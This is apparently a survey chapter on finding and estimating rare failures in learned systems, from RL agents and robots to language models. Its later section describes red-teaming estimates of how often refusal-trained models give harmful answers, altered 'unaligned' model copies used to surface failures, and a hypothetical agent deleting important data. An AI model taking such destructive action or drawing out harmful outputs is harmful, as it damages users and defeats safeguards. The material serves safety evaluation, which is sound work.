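When a run returns only pass or fail, a search needs some other indication of where the failures are. Agents that learn by trial and error provide one, because they fail often while learning and the training log usually records when they failed.

### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

Uesato and colleagues assume that a fully trained agent fails in the same kinds of situations as earlier, weaker versions of it, but less often. They tested this assumption on a humanoid that must stay standing and a car that must avoid the walls of a race track.

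For each agent, the researchers used the log to train a *failure predictor*, a model that takes a starting condition and returns a chance of failure. The model also takes as input how far the agent's training had progressed and how much random noise the training procedure was adding to the agent's actions at that point. The researchers left out the early part of training, when the agents failed very often, and kept the last 150,000 episodes for the car and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.

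This can work if, for example, the chance of failure is $g(x) \times h$, where $g$ depends only on the starting condition $x$ and $h$ only on the agent's skill. An earlier version with an $h$ 1,000 times higher produces 1,000 times as many failures from which to learn $g$. The predictor's estimate of the finished agent's $h$ may be badly wrong, but that doesn't change which starting conditions it ranks as most dangerous.

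To search for a failure, the tester draws 1,000 tracks or 10,000 postures from the operating distribution and runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. If the agent passes, the tester draws a new set. The table gives the average number of episodes until the first failure. Each figure is the median over five separately trained agents, with the range in brackets.

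| | Random testing | Replaying training failures | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,000 (200–2,700) | no better than random | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 33 (19–56) |

Training the predictor took computing time but no extra simulation. Including training, the time to find a failure fell from 2.7 hours to about 6 minutes for the car and from 77 hours to about 76 minutes for the humanoid. These 27-fold and 61-fold speedups are much smaller than the reductions in episode counts, although the predictor needs training only once for many searches.

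Replaying old failures tests the stricter assumption that the finished agent fails from exactly the same starting conditions. For one humanoid, none of the recorded failures still caused a fall, so the tester had to go back to random testing. The predictor still found failures in every humanoid within 56 episodes on average, so it had learned something general about dangerous postures rather than just memorising the recorded failures.

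Larger sets of candidates also helped. With ten times as many, the median fell to 3 episodes for the car and 11 for the humanoid. With a tenth as many, it rose to 23 and 173. This suggests that the highest predictions were not mostly mistakes, since choosing more extreme ones would otherwise have made the search worse.

### The square-root rule

Uesato and colleagues use the predictor to build a proposal distribution for estimating a failure probability by importance sampling. The humanoid's falls depend partly on hidden chance events, so each posture $x$ has a probability of failure $g(x)$, usually strictly between 0 and 1.

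It seems natural to draw postures in proportion to $f(x)\,g(x)$, where $f$ is the operating distribution, but this is the wrong choice. A run drawn from a proposal $q$ contributes $f(x)/q(x)$ to the estimate if it fails and nothing if it passes. The average of the squared contribution is

$$\int \frac{f(x)^2\, g(x)}{q(x)}\, dx.$$

The mean contribution is always the failure probability $p$, so the proposal that makes this integral smallest also has the smallest variance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the integral can't be lower than $\left(\int f(x)\sqrt{g(x)}\,dx\right)^2$, and it reaches that value when

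$$q^\ast(x) = \frac{f(x)\sqrt{g(x)}}{\int f(x')\sqrt{g(x')}\,dx'}.$$

The best proposal therefore weights each starting condition by the square root of its chance of failure. If every starting condition has some chance of failing, weighting by $g$ itself would make the integral equal to $p$, the same value as for Monte Carlo testing, so the predictor would bring no gain.

Suppose 1 percent of postures are shaky and lead to a fall one time in 100, while the rest are steady and lead to a fall one time in a million. The failure probability is about one in 10,000, and Monte Carlo testing needs about 990,000 runs to estimate it to within 10 percent. Weighting by $g$ starts 99 percent of the runs from shaky postures and needs just as many runs. Falls from steady postures become extremely rare in the sample, but each counts 10,000 times as much as a fall from a shaky one, so the estimate depends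 on whether any occur. Weighting by $\sqrt{g}$ splits the runs about evenly between the two groups and needs about 39,000 runs.

If the starting condition fully determines the outcome, $g$ is either 0 or 1, so it equals its own square root. The rule then gives the ideal proposal for deterministic systems, which is the operating distribution restricted to failures.

In practice, the tester draws a posture from the operating distribution and keeps it with probability $\sqrt{\hat g(x)}$, where $\hat g$ is the predictor's output. Rejecting a posture takes almost no compute because the agent never runs on it. A predictor that is wrong by the same factor everywhere gives the same proposal as a correct one. The tester may want to raise the exponent above one half if the predictor overestimates the chance of failure, or lower it if the predictor underestimates it. The estimate is still right on average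 as long as the predictor never gives zero to a posture from which the agent can fail.

Uesato and colleagues measured how many runs each method needed for 95 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of three of the true value. The number fell from 11,000 to 750 for the car, a factor of about 14, and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid, a factor of 34. These reductions are far smaller than those for finding a first failure, because an estimate has to account for every kind of failure in the right proportion.

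They took the true values from 5 million random episodes for the car and 20 million for the humanoid, so the comparison would detect a predictor that overlooked most failures. A predictor that overlooked only half of them would still pass, because estimates within a factor of three of the true value counted as correct. However, they report that their method also did better at stricter and looser tolerances.

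The estimates also helped the researchers choose between 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training. In random testing, 36 versions never failed, so the results gave no basis for choosing among them. The version selected with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one selected by random testing. Taking the last version would have been a poor choice, because reliability rose and fell during training.

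### How well old failures predict new ones

The approach stops working if the finished agent fails in ways its predecessors did not. Developers can cause this by training the agent on situations the predictor marks as dangerous, because the remaining failures will tend to be ones the predictor misses. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. The random tests protect the estimate only if failures are common enough for them to find several.

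In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide data for checking the assumption. They took starting conditions from the training logs of three agents and ran the trained agents on them again. One agent parks a car, one keeps a humanoid upright, and one steers a car along a road using camera images. The percentages below are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's counts and rounded failure rates.

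| Task | Recorded failures that failed again | Recorded passes that now failed | Failures of the finished agent that the log had recorded as passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 40% | 0.5% | 30% |
| Humanoid | 41% | 4% | 57% |
| Road driving | 62% | 6% | 44% |

A recorded failure therefore meant that another was about ten times as likely for the humanoid and the road car, and about 90 times as likely for parking. Another failure was still far from certain, and over half of the finished humanoid's failures came from conditions in which an earlier version had passed. Chance probably explains some of the changes, since training adds random noise to an agent's actions. The finished agents failed in between 1.4 and 12.8 percent of these runs, so the data provide little information about agents that fail once in 100,000.

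A failure predictor also provides a graded score, which the pass/fail outcome lacked, so a search method can use it in place of the simulator. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) does this with a tool called Indago. Indago can start from a recorded failure, find the setting that most affects the predicted chance of failure, and change it to raise that prediction. For example, the fully trained parking agent may now handle a layout it once failed on, but fail again if the car starts facing away from its space. Indago runs the agent only on the final candidates. It found 50 percent more failures than Uesato and colleagues' method of picking from random draws, and the failures were more varied.

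Starting from known failures can inflate that count, because the search may return to them. Xu and colleagues therefore counted only failures that were not in the log. They gave every method 50 simulator runs and repeated each experiment ten times. On the parking task, random testing found 0.5 new failures on average. Picking from random draws using the averaged predictions of ten networks of Indago's type found 2.7, and an evolutionary search using the same predictions found 11.2. On the road-driving task, the evolutionary search lost its advantage. It found 5.5 new failures, while picking from random draws found 6.4, because searches that began with known failures used many of their runs repeating them.

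The paper's own method, DreamTest, also uses what the agent observed and did at every step, which training logs usually record along with the final result. DreamTest learns to predict these steps, simulates several episodes from a new starting condition, and averages the predicted chances of failure. Its best combinations with a search found 14.5 new failures for parking (11.2 for the best alternative), 21.5 for the humanoid (17.6) and 12.2 for road driving (6.8). The difference for the humanoid could be due to chance.

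A failure counted as new unless all its settings, rounded to four decimal places, matched those of a recorded failure, so nearly identical failures could count as different. Xu and colleagues therefore also grouped the failures by how the agent behaved. When they varied the number of groups from 2 to 40, DreamTest's failures almost always covered the most groups.

*The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) instead makes variety a goal of the search, alongside Indago's predicted chance of failure. Xu and colleagues ran a multi-objective version of Indago on the parking task and found 5.7 new failures. The best search with a single Indago network and no variety goal found 5.4, so adding the variety goal made little difference to the number of failures.

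All these methods require the developer's training log. An outside tester who receives only the finished agent usually doesn't have this log, so has to assume something about the failures themselves.

### Mapping failure regions

Moss and colleagues assume that failures form regions, so a disturbance close to a known failure is likely to cause a failure too. Their method, *Bayesian safety validation*, fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. Because a Gaussian process can predict any real number, they convert each pass or fail to log-odds before fitting, then convert the predictions back to a chance of failure $\hat g(x)$ between 0 and 1. The model also gives an uncertainty $s(x)$ and predicts a 50% chance of failure where there is no data nearby.

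Each round consists of three runs, chosen by different rules. The first run explores, at the point with the highest value of

$$s(x)\, f(x)^{1/(\alpha t)},$$

where $t$ is the number of the round and $\alpha$ is a constant. The exponent shrinks over time, so the search begins with likely disturbances and gradually gives unlikely ones equal attention. The second run refines the edge of a failure region, at the point with the highest value of

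$$\big[\hat g(x)\,(1-\hat g(x)) + 0.1\, s(x)\big]\, f(x)^{1/(\alpha t)}.$$

The product $\hat g(1-\hat g)$ is largest when the predicted chance of failure is one half, which is the model's predicted boundary. The third run is a random draw from the region where the model predicts failure, and more likely disturbances are drawn more often.

To estimate the failure probability of a deterministic system, the method uses the model to classify each point on a 500 by 500 grid over the input space. It adds up the operating density at the predicted failures and divides by the total density over the grid. This takes no further runs of the system, and the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the model has located the boundaries.

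Moss and colleagues tested each combination of rules on the problem with two square failure regions, using 90 runs and repeating each test five times.

| Rules | Runs that failed | Error in the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | 4% | 4% |
| Refine boundaries | 41% | 94% |
| Sample failures | 71% | 22% |
| Explore and refine | 19% | 18% |
| Explore and sample | 32% | 10% |
| Refine and sample | 44% | 25% |
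| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

Refining boundaries was by far the worst rule to use alone, because without exploration the search can keep working on the edge of one failure region and miss the other. Exploration provided most of the accuracy. Adding the other two rules to it reduced the error only slightly, but the search then found about seven times as many failures, and the most likely failure it found had about eight times the operating density.

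#### The runway detector

The main application was a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. The tester varied the approach angle from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. A flight simulator turned each pair of values into an image, and the run failed if the network did not detect the runway. The operating distribution gave more weight to short distances and to angles near 3 degrees.

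The search made 999 runs in 333 rounds and found 571 failures, in several separate regions. The same number of random draws from the operating distribution would have produced about six. The estimated failure probability settled at 0.0058 after just over 400 runs. The true value is unknown. About 17,000 random runs would have measured it to within 10 percent, but Moss and colleagues report no such check.

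#### Where the assumption was easy to meet

On three invented problems, where they could check the error, the method's estimates were off by 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1 percent after 999 runs. The same model fitted to random tests spread evenly over the input space was off by 26, 17 and 5 percent. Choosing the tests well therefore greatly reduced the error, even with only pass/fail outcomes.

However, two of the three problems are smooth functions with a threshold. In one, a run fails when Himmelblau's function, a standard test case for optimisation methods, is 15 or less. The method receives only the pass/fail outcome, but because the underlying function is smooth, the failures form a few compact regions with rounded edges, which suit a Gaussian process. None of the three problems has failures scattered in small patches.

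The failure regions were also large. Among tests spread evenly over the input space, about a third failed in one problem and about 5 percent in each of the others. Even at 5 percent, evenly spread tests would find a first failure within about 20 tests on average. In the problem where a third of these tests failed, failures were rare only under the operating distribution. Chen and Merkel proved that even ideal spacing saves at most half the tests, and this limit would have applied to exploration if the failing region had filled a millionth of the input space.

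Moss and colleagues also tried a graded output on one of the smooth problems, but they used a different operating distribution for that test, so it doesn't show how the graded output affected the error. The error was 1.2 percent with the graded output and 0.1 percent without it.

The method's main practical limit is the number of inputs. All the deterministic tests had two. An equally fine grid would have 125 million points with three inputs and about $4 \times 10^{21}$ with eight. Moss and colleagues suggest adaptive importance sampling for larger problems. Fitting the Gaussian process is a separate difficulty, because the computation required grows with the cube of the number of runs. When outcomes are partly random, the method replaces the grid with weighted results from the actual runs. Moss and colleagues tested this version on a decision-making agent with one input, its starting position.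 About 9 percent of the search's runs failed, compared with 0.041 percent of random runs.

### Searching without a distance reward

A test that lasts 50 time steps, with several disturbances at each, has far too many possible inputs to cover with a grid. Adaptive stress testing handles such tests by training an adversary, which is normally rewarded for getting close to a failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) removed that reward and assumed instead that a search should focus on what it has rarely tried.

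*Go-Explore* is an algorithm for video games in which a player must complete a long series of actions before scoring any points. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. In each round it picks one, favouring those it has rarely visited, returns to it by repeating the actions that led there, and then tries random actions. This way it doesn't have to rediscover the first half of a long sequence to explore the second half.

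Koren and Kochenderfer applied Go-Explore to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. At every time step, the adversary chose the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's readings of the pedestrian's position and speed. They compared Go-Explore with Monte Carlo tree search and with an adversary controlled by a neural network, giving each the same number of iterations.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
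|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for closeness | yes | no | no |
| Pedestrian's starting distance from the middle of the lane | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Time steps | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Neural-network adversary | failure found | none | none |
| Tree search | failure found | failure found | none |
| Go-Explore | failure found | failure found | failure found |

The neural network found the most likely failures in the easy case. It found none in the other cases, where it could learn from passing runs only which disturbances are likely.

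The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the distance reward, because the easy case also starts the pedestrian 2 m closer, where average behaviour is enough to cause a collision. Comparing the medium and hard cases gives a cleaner test of how the number of decisions affects the search. Both cases last five seconds, but the hard one divides that time into twice as many decisions, and this change alone made the tree search fail.

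Go-Explore's success may not be due to novelty alone. To keep the simulator a black box, Koren and Kochenderfer labelled each situation only by the time step and a rounded version of the latest disturbance, so two runs with completely different positions can have the same label. Go-Explore and the tree search also drew their random disturbances evenly from the allowed range, so large ones came up often. The experiments did not include a purely random search over the same range, which would have shown how much this sampling contributed.

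Once any method has found a failure, a second stage can look for a more likely version of it. The *backwards algorithm* trains a neural network from the last step of a known failure, then from the step before, and so on until the network controls the whole run. It found more likely versions of every method's failures in all three cases. In the easy case, where the best possible result is known, it brought the results of the first-stage tree search and neural network close to that result. The improvement took additional computation, with batches ten times as large as in the first stage.

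### Robots that fail often

Robot arm tasks are naturally pass/fail, because the arm either puts the object in the right place or doesn't. Many recently tested controllers fail so often that finding a failure takes no effort, so researchers use the tests to learn which conditions cause failures.

In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) assumes that tests are most informative when success and failure are about equally likely. Kim tested a scripted controller that uses a Franka Panda arm to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. Eight conditions were varied, including the object's weight, size and friction, the number of obstacles, and errors in the positions of the arm's joints. The first 10,000 simulated attempts covered the whole range of these conditions evenly, and 33.3 percent succeeded.

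Kim then divided the range of each continuous condition into ten parts and identified the parts with success rates between 30 and 70 percent. Kim ran another 10,000 attempts, concentrated on combinations of these parts, and 63.9 percent succeeded. This second stage found fewer failures than the first, 3,615 compared with 6,668, because it was meant to locate the boundary between success and failure. The experiment, including 10,000 attempts by a second arm, took less than 14 hours on one graphics card.

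The benefit of the second stage is uncertain. Kim fitted a model that predicts failure from the conditions and measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random failed attempt as riskier than a random successful one. The AUC rose from 0.754 with the first stage alone to 0.780 with both, but the second model had twice as much data, so it should be compared with a baseline of 20,000 evenly spread attempts. Kim gives an AUC of 0.754 for that baseline, the same as for 10,000. The figure for 20,000 attempts near the boundary, 0.760, is only an estimate.

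Only 31.1 percent of the second-stage attempts fell in the target zone, where success rates are middling. Kim expected about 40 percent from even sampling within the narrowed ranges. One likely reason for the shortfall is that the method chooses each range separately. A weight that gives middling results on average may lead to almost certain failure when friction is low and almost certain success when it is high.

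The fitted model does give engineers a simple rule. For an object of mass $m$ in kilograms, it predicts an even chance of success when the friction coefficient is

$$\mu^\ast(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419\,m}{3.691 - 1.400\,m}.$$

A 0.1 kg object needs a coefficient of about 0.43. For a 1 kg object, Kim gives 0.62, but the formula gives 0.82. An engineer who relied on 0.62 would expect the arm to handle objects that the model predicts it will drop or miss more than half the time.

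Kim also tested seven models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. All seven failed in all 68 test scenarios, while the scripted controller succeeded in every one. One of the models, a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, had succeeded in 97.65 percent of tests in a different simulator. Kim attributes the difference to the change of simulator, but the objects, camera views and layouts changed too. A fault in the software that passes images and commands between the simulator and the models could also have caused the failures. The scripted controller's success would rule this out only if the controller used the same software. When a system fails in every scenario, searching for failures isn't useful until someone has identified the cause.

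Reinforcement learning is another way to search for conditions that make a robot fail. *RoboMD* (2024) trains an adversary that changes the robot's surroundings step by step and earns a reward when the robot fails. The paper uses this method instead of training a classifier because labelled examples of rare failures are hard to obtain. But an adversary rewarded only for failures is also hard to train when failures are rare, because it learns little until it has caused some. The approach suits robots that fail fairly often. A search for rarer failures would need extra guidance, such as the margins that Mensah and Kress-Gazit extract from robot benchmarks.

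Repeating a test can also turn pass/fail outcomes into a graded score. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) looks for small changes to an object's shape that make a robot fail. Its grasping experiments used 22 common objects that the robot could pick up at least a quarter of the time, with 64 attempts per object in random positions. A search can use the success rate over those attempts to tell whether a slightly different shape is harder to grasp. At a true success rate of 50 percent, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so only large differences stand out.

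This works only if the robot fails reasonably often. Suppose one shape causes a failure in one attempt out of 110,000 and another causes failures ten times as often. Both would almost always pass all 64 attempts, so the results would not show which shape is worse.

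## Experiments on rare outputs of language models

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. An agent built on a language model generates its commands the same way, so the same request can lead to a different sequence of commands each time.

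For example, an agent that deletes important data may have listed some folders, changed a permission and issued a delete command, each of which is harmless in most other runs. A tester therefore has to look at the whole sequence of actions to give a yes-or-no answer on whether the failure happened.

A tester may want to know which requests lead to the deletion, how often it happens across all the requests that users send, or how often it happens when the agent gets the same request repeatedly. Finding a request that causes the failure doesn't show how often users would send it, and testing each request once can miss failures that appear only with repetition. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, always chose the most probable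 token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it generated 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could also shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one fixed request can be a poor guide to how often the requests that users send produce harmful answers.

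### Rare outputs across many inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied frequency across inputs. Their models always choose the most probable token, so only the input is random, and the event is that the model chooses one particular token next. This event has a natural graded score. Before choosing, the model computes a number called a *logit* for every token and picks the token with the highest. For a target token $v$ with logit $z_v$, the score is

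$$z_v - \max_{j \ne v} z_j,$$

which is positive when the model picks $v$ and otherwise shows how far $v$ was from winning.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use this margin for multilevel splitting. Small random steps are difficult in text because it changes only in whole tokens, so their random walks move through the model's internal activations, the 512 numbers from which the last layer computes the logits. Parulekar and Liu fit a probability distribution to activations recorded on ordinary inputs and run the walks on that distribution. This method estimates the event's probability but doesn't find an input that causes it, and the estimate is only as accurate as the fitted distribution.

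They tested the method on three small models, with one, two and four layers, using 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The reference values came from about 4.3 billion random inputs. That gives only about four occurrences of the rarest tokens, so their reference values have a relative error of roughly 50 percent.

Wu and Hilton's importance-sampling methods, which search over input text, often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they found no input that produced those tokens. Another of their methods, which recombines parts of recorded activations as if they were independent, never returned zero but tended to overestimate. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. Some estimates were far too low because the fitted distribution had the wrong tails. When overestimates and underestimates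 were penalized equally, splitting did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the recombination method did better.

In the original benchmark, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring it, which hid any estimates of zero. They fitted the adjustment formula to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have for a new model.

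### An altered model as the proposal

Data deletion has no such margin. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) therefore count failures with a yes/no rule and guide the search with a separate smooth signal, which can be much cruder than the perfect score. The input stays fixed, and all the randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens.

Their proposal distribution is a copy of the model with slightly different parameters. The tester draws $N$ texts from the copy, keeps those that satisfy the yes/no rule, and gives each one the usual importance-sampling weight. To compute this weight, the tester divides the original model's probability for each token by the copy's and multiplies the ratios together.

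Training the copy takes 300 steps. At each step, the copy generates 128 texts, and the algorithm adjusts the copy's weights to increase the smooth signal minus a penalty. In most tests, the event was that a chosen token appears somewhere in the text, and the signal was the logarithm of that token's probability, averaged over all positions. This signal is informative even in texts where the token never appears, so training can start without any observed failures. The penalty measures how far the copy's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's. The algorithm increases the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven.

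The penalty matters because making failures common is only half of the task. If a share $r$ of the copy's texts fail, the squared relative error of the estimate is

$$e^2 = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{D}{r}\right],$$

where $D$ is zero if the copy produces the different kinds of failure in their true proportions and grows as the proportions become distorted. Suppose a quarter of the copy's texts fail. With the right proportions, 300 texts give a relative error of 10 percent. Now suppose that the original model fails equally often in two ways, but only 1 percent of the copy's failures are of the second kind. Then $D$ is about 24, and the same accuracy takes about 10,000 texts. As with the sensor that has two failure modes, the estimate can still look stable while missing a kind of failure that the copy never produces.

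This method is not black-box, because it needs the model's weights to build the copy and the probability of every token under both models to reweight the results.

### Results on 319 events

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events, using GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. In 246 of them, a chosen token had to appear in a text of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. These events are artificial, but their true probabilities are easy to find. Instead of waiting for token $v$ to appear, the researchers took ordinary texts and added up the model's probability of choosing it at each step until it did appear:

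$$\sum_{t=1}^{L} f(v \mid y_{<t})\, \mathbf{1}\{v \text{ has not yet appeared}\}.$$

Here $f(v \mid y_{<t})$ is the model's probability of choosing $v$ given the tokens before position $t$, and $L$ is the length of the text. The average of this sum over many texts equals the probability of the event. With about a million texts, the relative error was 0.74 percent for an event with a probability of four in a billion.

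For token events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo testing, even counting the compute used for training. For 50-token events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, an estimate took about 37 minutes on one graphics card, compared with about 25 days for plain testing. Both estimates had to be within a factor of ten of the truth 95 percent of the time. Plain testing meets this loose standard once the event is 95 percent likely to have occurred at least once, which takes about $3/p$ runs, where $p$ is the event's probability.

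The remaining error is large in absolute terms. With 128 texts per estimate after training, the error for GPT-2 Small on events rarer than one in ten million was about 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15, again at the 95 percent level. An estimate for an event with a true probability of one in 100 million could therefore be anywhere from one in 1.5 billion to one in 7 million. More texts reduce the error, but the advantage over plain testing shrinks as the required accuracy increases.

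The comparison with plain testing also leaves out a more efficient way to estimate these particular events. The method behind the reference values would need only about 5,600 ordinary texts to estimate the probability of the four-in-a-billion event to within 10 percent, while just training the altered copy of the model uses 38,400. An altered model is therefore unnecessary for estimating how often a single token appears, but the tests are valuable because they show that the altered-model method can recover a known answer using only a yes/no rule to count failures.

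Events that involve several tokens are more like an agent's chain of commands than single-token events are, and the method did less well on them. For the rarest event that required three words in a fixed order, with a probability of about 1.25 in a million, the gain including training was 35-fold. When the three words could come in any order, the largest gain was 11-fold. These events were more common than the single-token ones, which reduces the possible gain, but they were also harder to estimate. After training, the two estimates took 1,152 and 4,096 texts, while estimates for a single target token in 10-token texts took about 350, even for events at least ten times rarer. For the most common three-word events, training took far more computation than the method saved.

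None of the 319 events involved an agent taking actions, but a preliminary experiment tested using a necessary step, such as the delete command, as the signal. The researchers trained a copy of the model to produce one word more often, then used it to make estimates for events that also required other words. The estimates were still usable, but the error was larger for events further from the signal.

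### Methods that need examples or a score

Angell and colleagues also sample from an altered model and reweight the samples, but they build the altered model from examples of harmful and harmless outputs, then tune it on its own harmful outputs. Their method works when such examples are available and, like that of Yang and colleagues, requires the model's weights. On the 313 harmful requests, its estimates generally agreed with those from sampling 10,000 answers per request from the unaltered model, and it used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

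This check covers only fairly common failures, because 10,000 answers cannot measure a probability much below one in 10,000. It also leaves out requests for which none of the 10,000 answers was harmful. Among requests whose true probability of a harmful answer is one in 100,000, about one in ten will produce at least one by chance, and the reference values for those requests will be at least ten times too high. Angell and colleagues report one estimate as low as five in a trillion, which no experiment of this size could confirm.

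In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) learn scores for unfinished texts. Their algorithm copies the promising texts and drops the others, much as splitting does. For a yes/no event, learning these scores also requires examples in which the event occurred. Yang and colleagues tried a version that used their own signal instead of learned scores, and it was slightly less efficient than plain testing on ten rare token events. The algorithm had kept copying a few beginnings, so the finished texts were too similar. This does not show how well learned scores would have worked.

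*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires a graded score $c$ but no examples or weights. The method cuts a text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the new text using the rule from simulated annealing. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the score counts, and because the aim is to sample, it stays fixed for thousands of steps before it changes. Because the model writes the new endings, the texts follow the model's distribution multiplied by $e^{-\beta c}$. The tester can correct for this known factor and combine the results for several values of $\beta$. The method can treat the model as a black box because the model only has to continue a partial text.

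Dorman and colleagues used the method to estimate how often an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. They scored readability with a standard formula. Some of their estimates were far below the probabilities that a sample of 4.2 million ordinary stories could measure, so they could not use that sample to check them. When they doubled the length of the random walks, some of the lowest estimates changed by nearly their full value. The search also revealed an unexpected failure in which many of the least readable stories repeated a syllable dozens of times, yet the model still gave them a high probability.

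Yang and colleagues ran this method on five of their token events, using their own smooth signal as the score. They gave it 128,000 texts per event, which by their count took 1.38 times as much compute as their own method.

| True probability, in a million | Altered model: share of texts with the token | Altered model: estimate, in a million | Score-guided sampling: share of texts with the token | Score-guided sampling: estimate, in a million |
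|---|---|---|---|---|
| 616 | 62% | 619 | 0.10% | 600 |
| 11.5 | 17% | 7.5 | 0.007% | 7.4 |
| 1.8 | 31% | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 35% | 0.094 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.014 | 26% | 0.013 | 0 | 0 |

Score-guided sampling was about as accurate on the two most common events but never produced the other three, all rarer than about one in 100,000. The test comes from a paper proposing a competing method, which used the same ten values of $\beta$ for every event. Those values were probably too low. On the most common event, guidance raised the share of texts with the token from 0.06 to only 0.10 percent, so the search barely differed from plain testing. Stronger guidance might have reached rarer events, or it might have got stuck on a few similar texts.

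### Extrapolating from common to rare behaviour

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, avoid searching for the rarest cases. Any single answer either shows a behaviour or doesn't, but the probability that a query produces it is a graded quantity. They measure this probability for a few hundred queries and use the ten highest values to predict how high it will get among many more. If one query in $n$ has a probability of at least $p_n$, they assume that for large $n$

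$$-\ln p_n = C\, n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the data. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability of at least one in a million, and one query in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. Then $-\ln p_n$ has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If it falls by another third with each further factor of ten, one query in 10,000 will reach about 0.2 percent and one in 100,000 about 1.7 percent.

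Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models from 2024, with queries seeking dangerous chemical or biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the other 28 percent were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

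Most of these tests replaced the real behaviour with the probability that the model writes one fixed sentence or keyword. The model can calculate this probability in a single pass, but it leaves out the many other ways to give the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted how many contained a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. If a tester has only such counts and they are all zero, there is no curve to fit. Angell and colleagues point out that their estimator could supply the missing probabilities if the tester has the model's weights.

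Jones and colleagues also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Users who change their requests in response to the model's answers would break this assumption. The forecasts also depend on the curve keeping its shape beyond the data, which nobody has checked for the billions of queries a widely used model receives.

### Judge models as risk functions

A tester who has only text needs a graded measure of how close an output is to failure, as time-to-collision is for cars. The obvious candidate is a *judge model*, a second language model that reads an output and rates how harmful it is. Angell and colleagues used one that scores outputs 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counted scores of at least 0.75 as harmful. To measure flattery and made-up facts, they used a judge that rates both the unwanted trait and the coherence of the text from 0 to 100, and counted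 an output as a failure if both ratings were at least 50. In both cases, they reduced the graded scores to a yes/no result and did not use them to guide the search.

Dorman and colleagues recommend smooth substitutes, such as models trained to predict human ratings, when the property of interest is very rare. But neither they nor Angell and colleagues test whether such scores rank near-failures correctly. For a search, a harmless text should count as close to failure if the model could easily have written a harmful one instead. A judge, however, rates the content of the finished text. It may give a flat refusal the lowest score even if one different token near the start would have led to a harmful answer. It may also give a middling score to a vague answer on a dangerous subject, although the model would almost never give a harmful one.

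Researchers could test this directly by taking harmless texts with different ratings, cutting each one partway through, letting the model finish it thousands of times, and checking whether texts with worse ratings lead to more failures. If the failures are very rare, the experiment would still need importance sampling to get enough of them to compare.

A coarse scale also limits the number of splitting steps. The five-level judge would allow only three, reaching 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If the failure probability is one in a billion, the geometric mean of the step probabilities is one in 1,000, so 1,000 texts per step would leave about one survivor each time. A scale from 0 to 100 allows more steps, but only if small differences in the judge's scores are meaningful.

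Mistakes by the judge also matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose the true failure probability is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless text in 10,000. The measured probability is then about 100 times too high, and around 99 percent of the flagged texts are harmless. A search guided by this judge would mostly learn to produce texts that the judge wrongly flags. The token events of Yang and colleagues avoid this problem because a program can check without error whether a word appears. Writing a rule to detect whether an agent has deleted something important is much harder.

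## Evidence from test tracks, public roads and industrial practice

The driving experiments described so far, including those on the commercial truck planner, took place in simulators. A simulated failure helps an engineer only if the real vehicle has the same fault, and a risk function is useful only if low scores correspond to real danger.

### From simulator to test track

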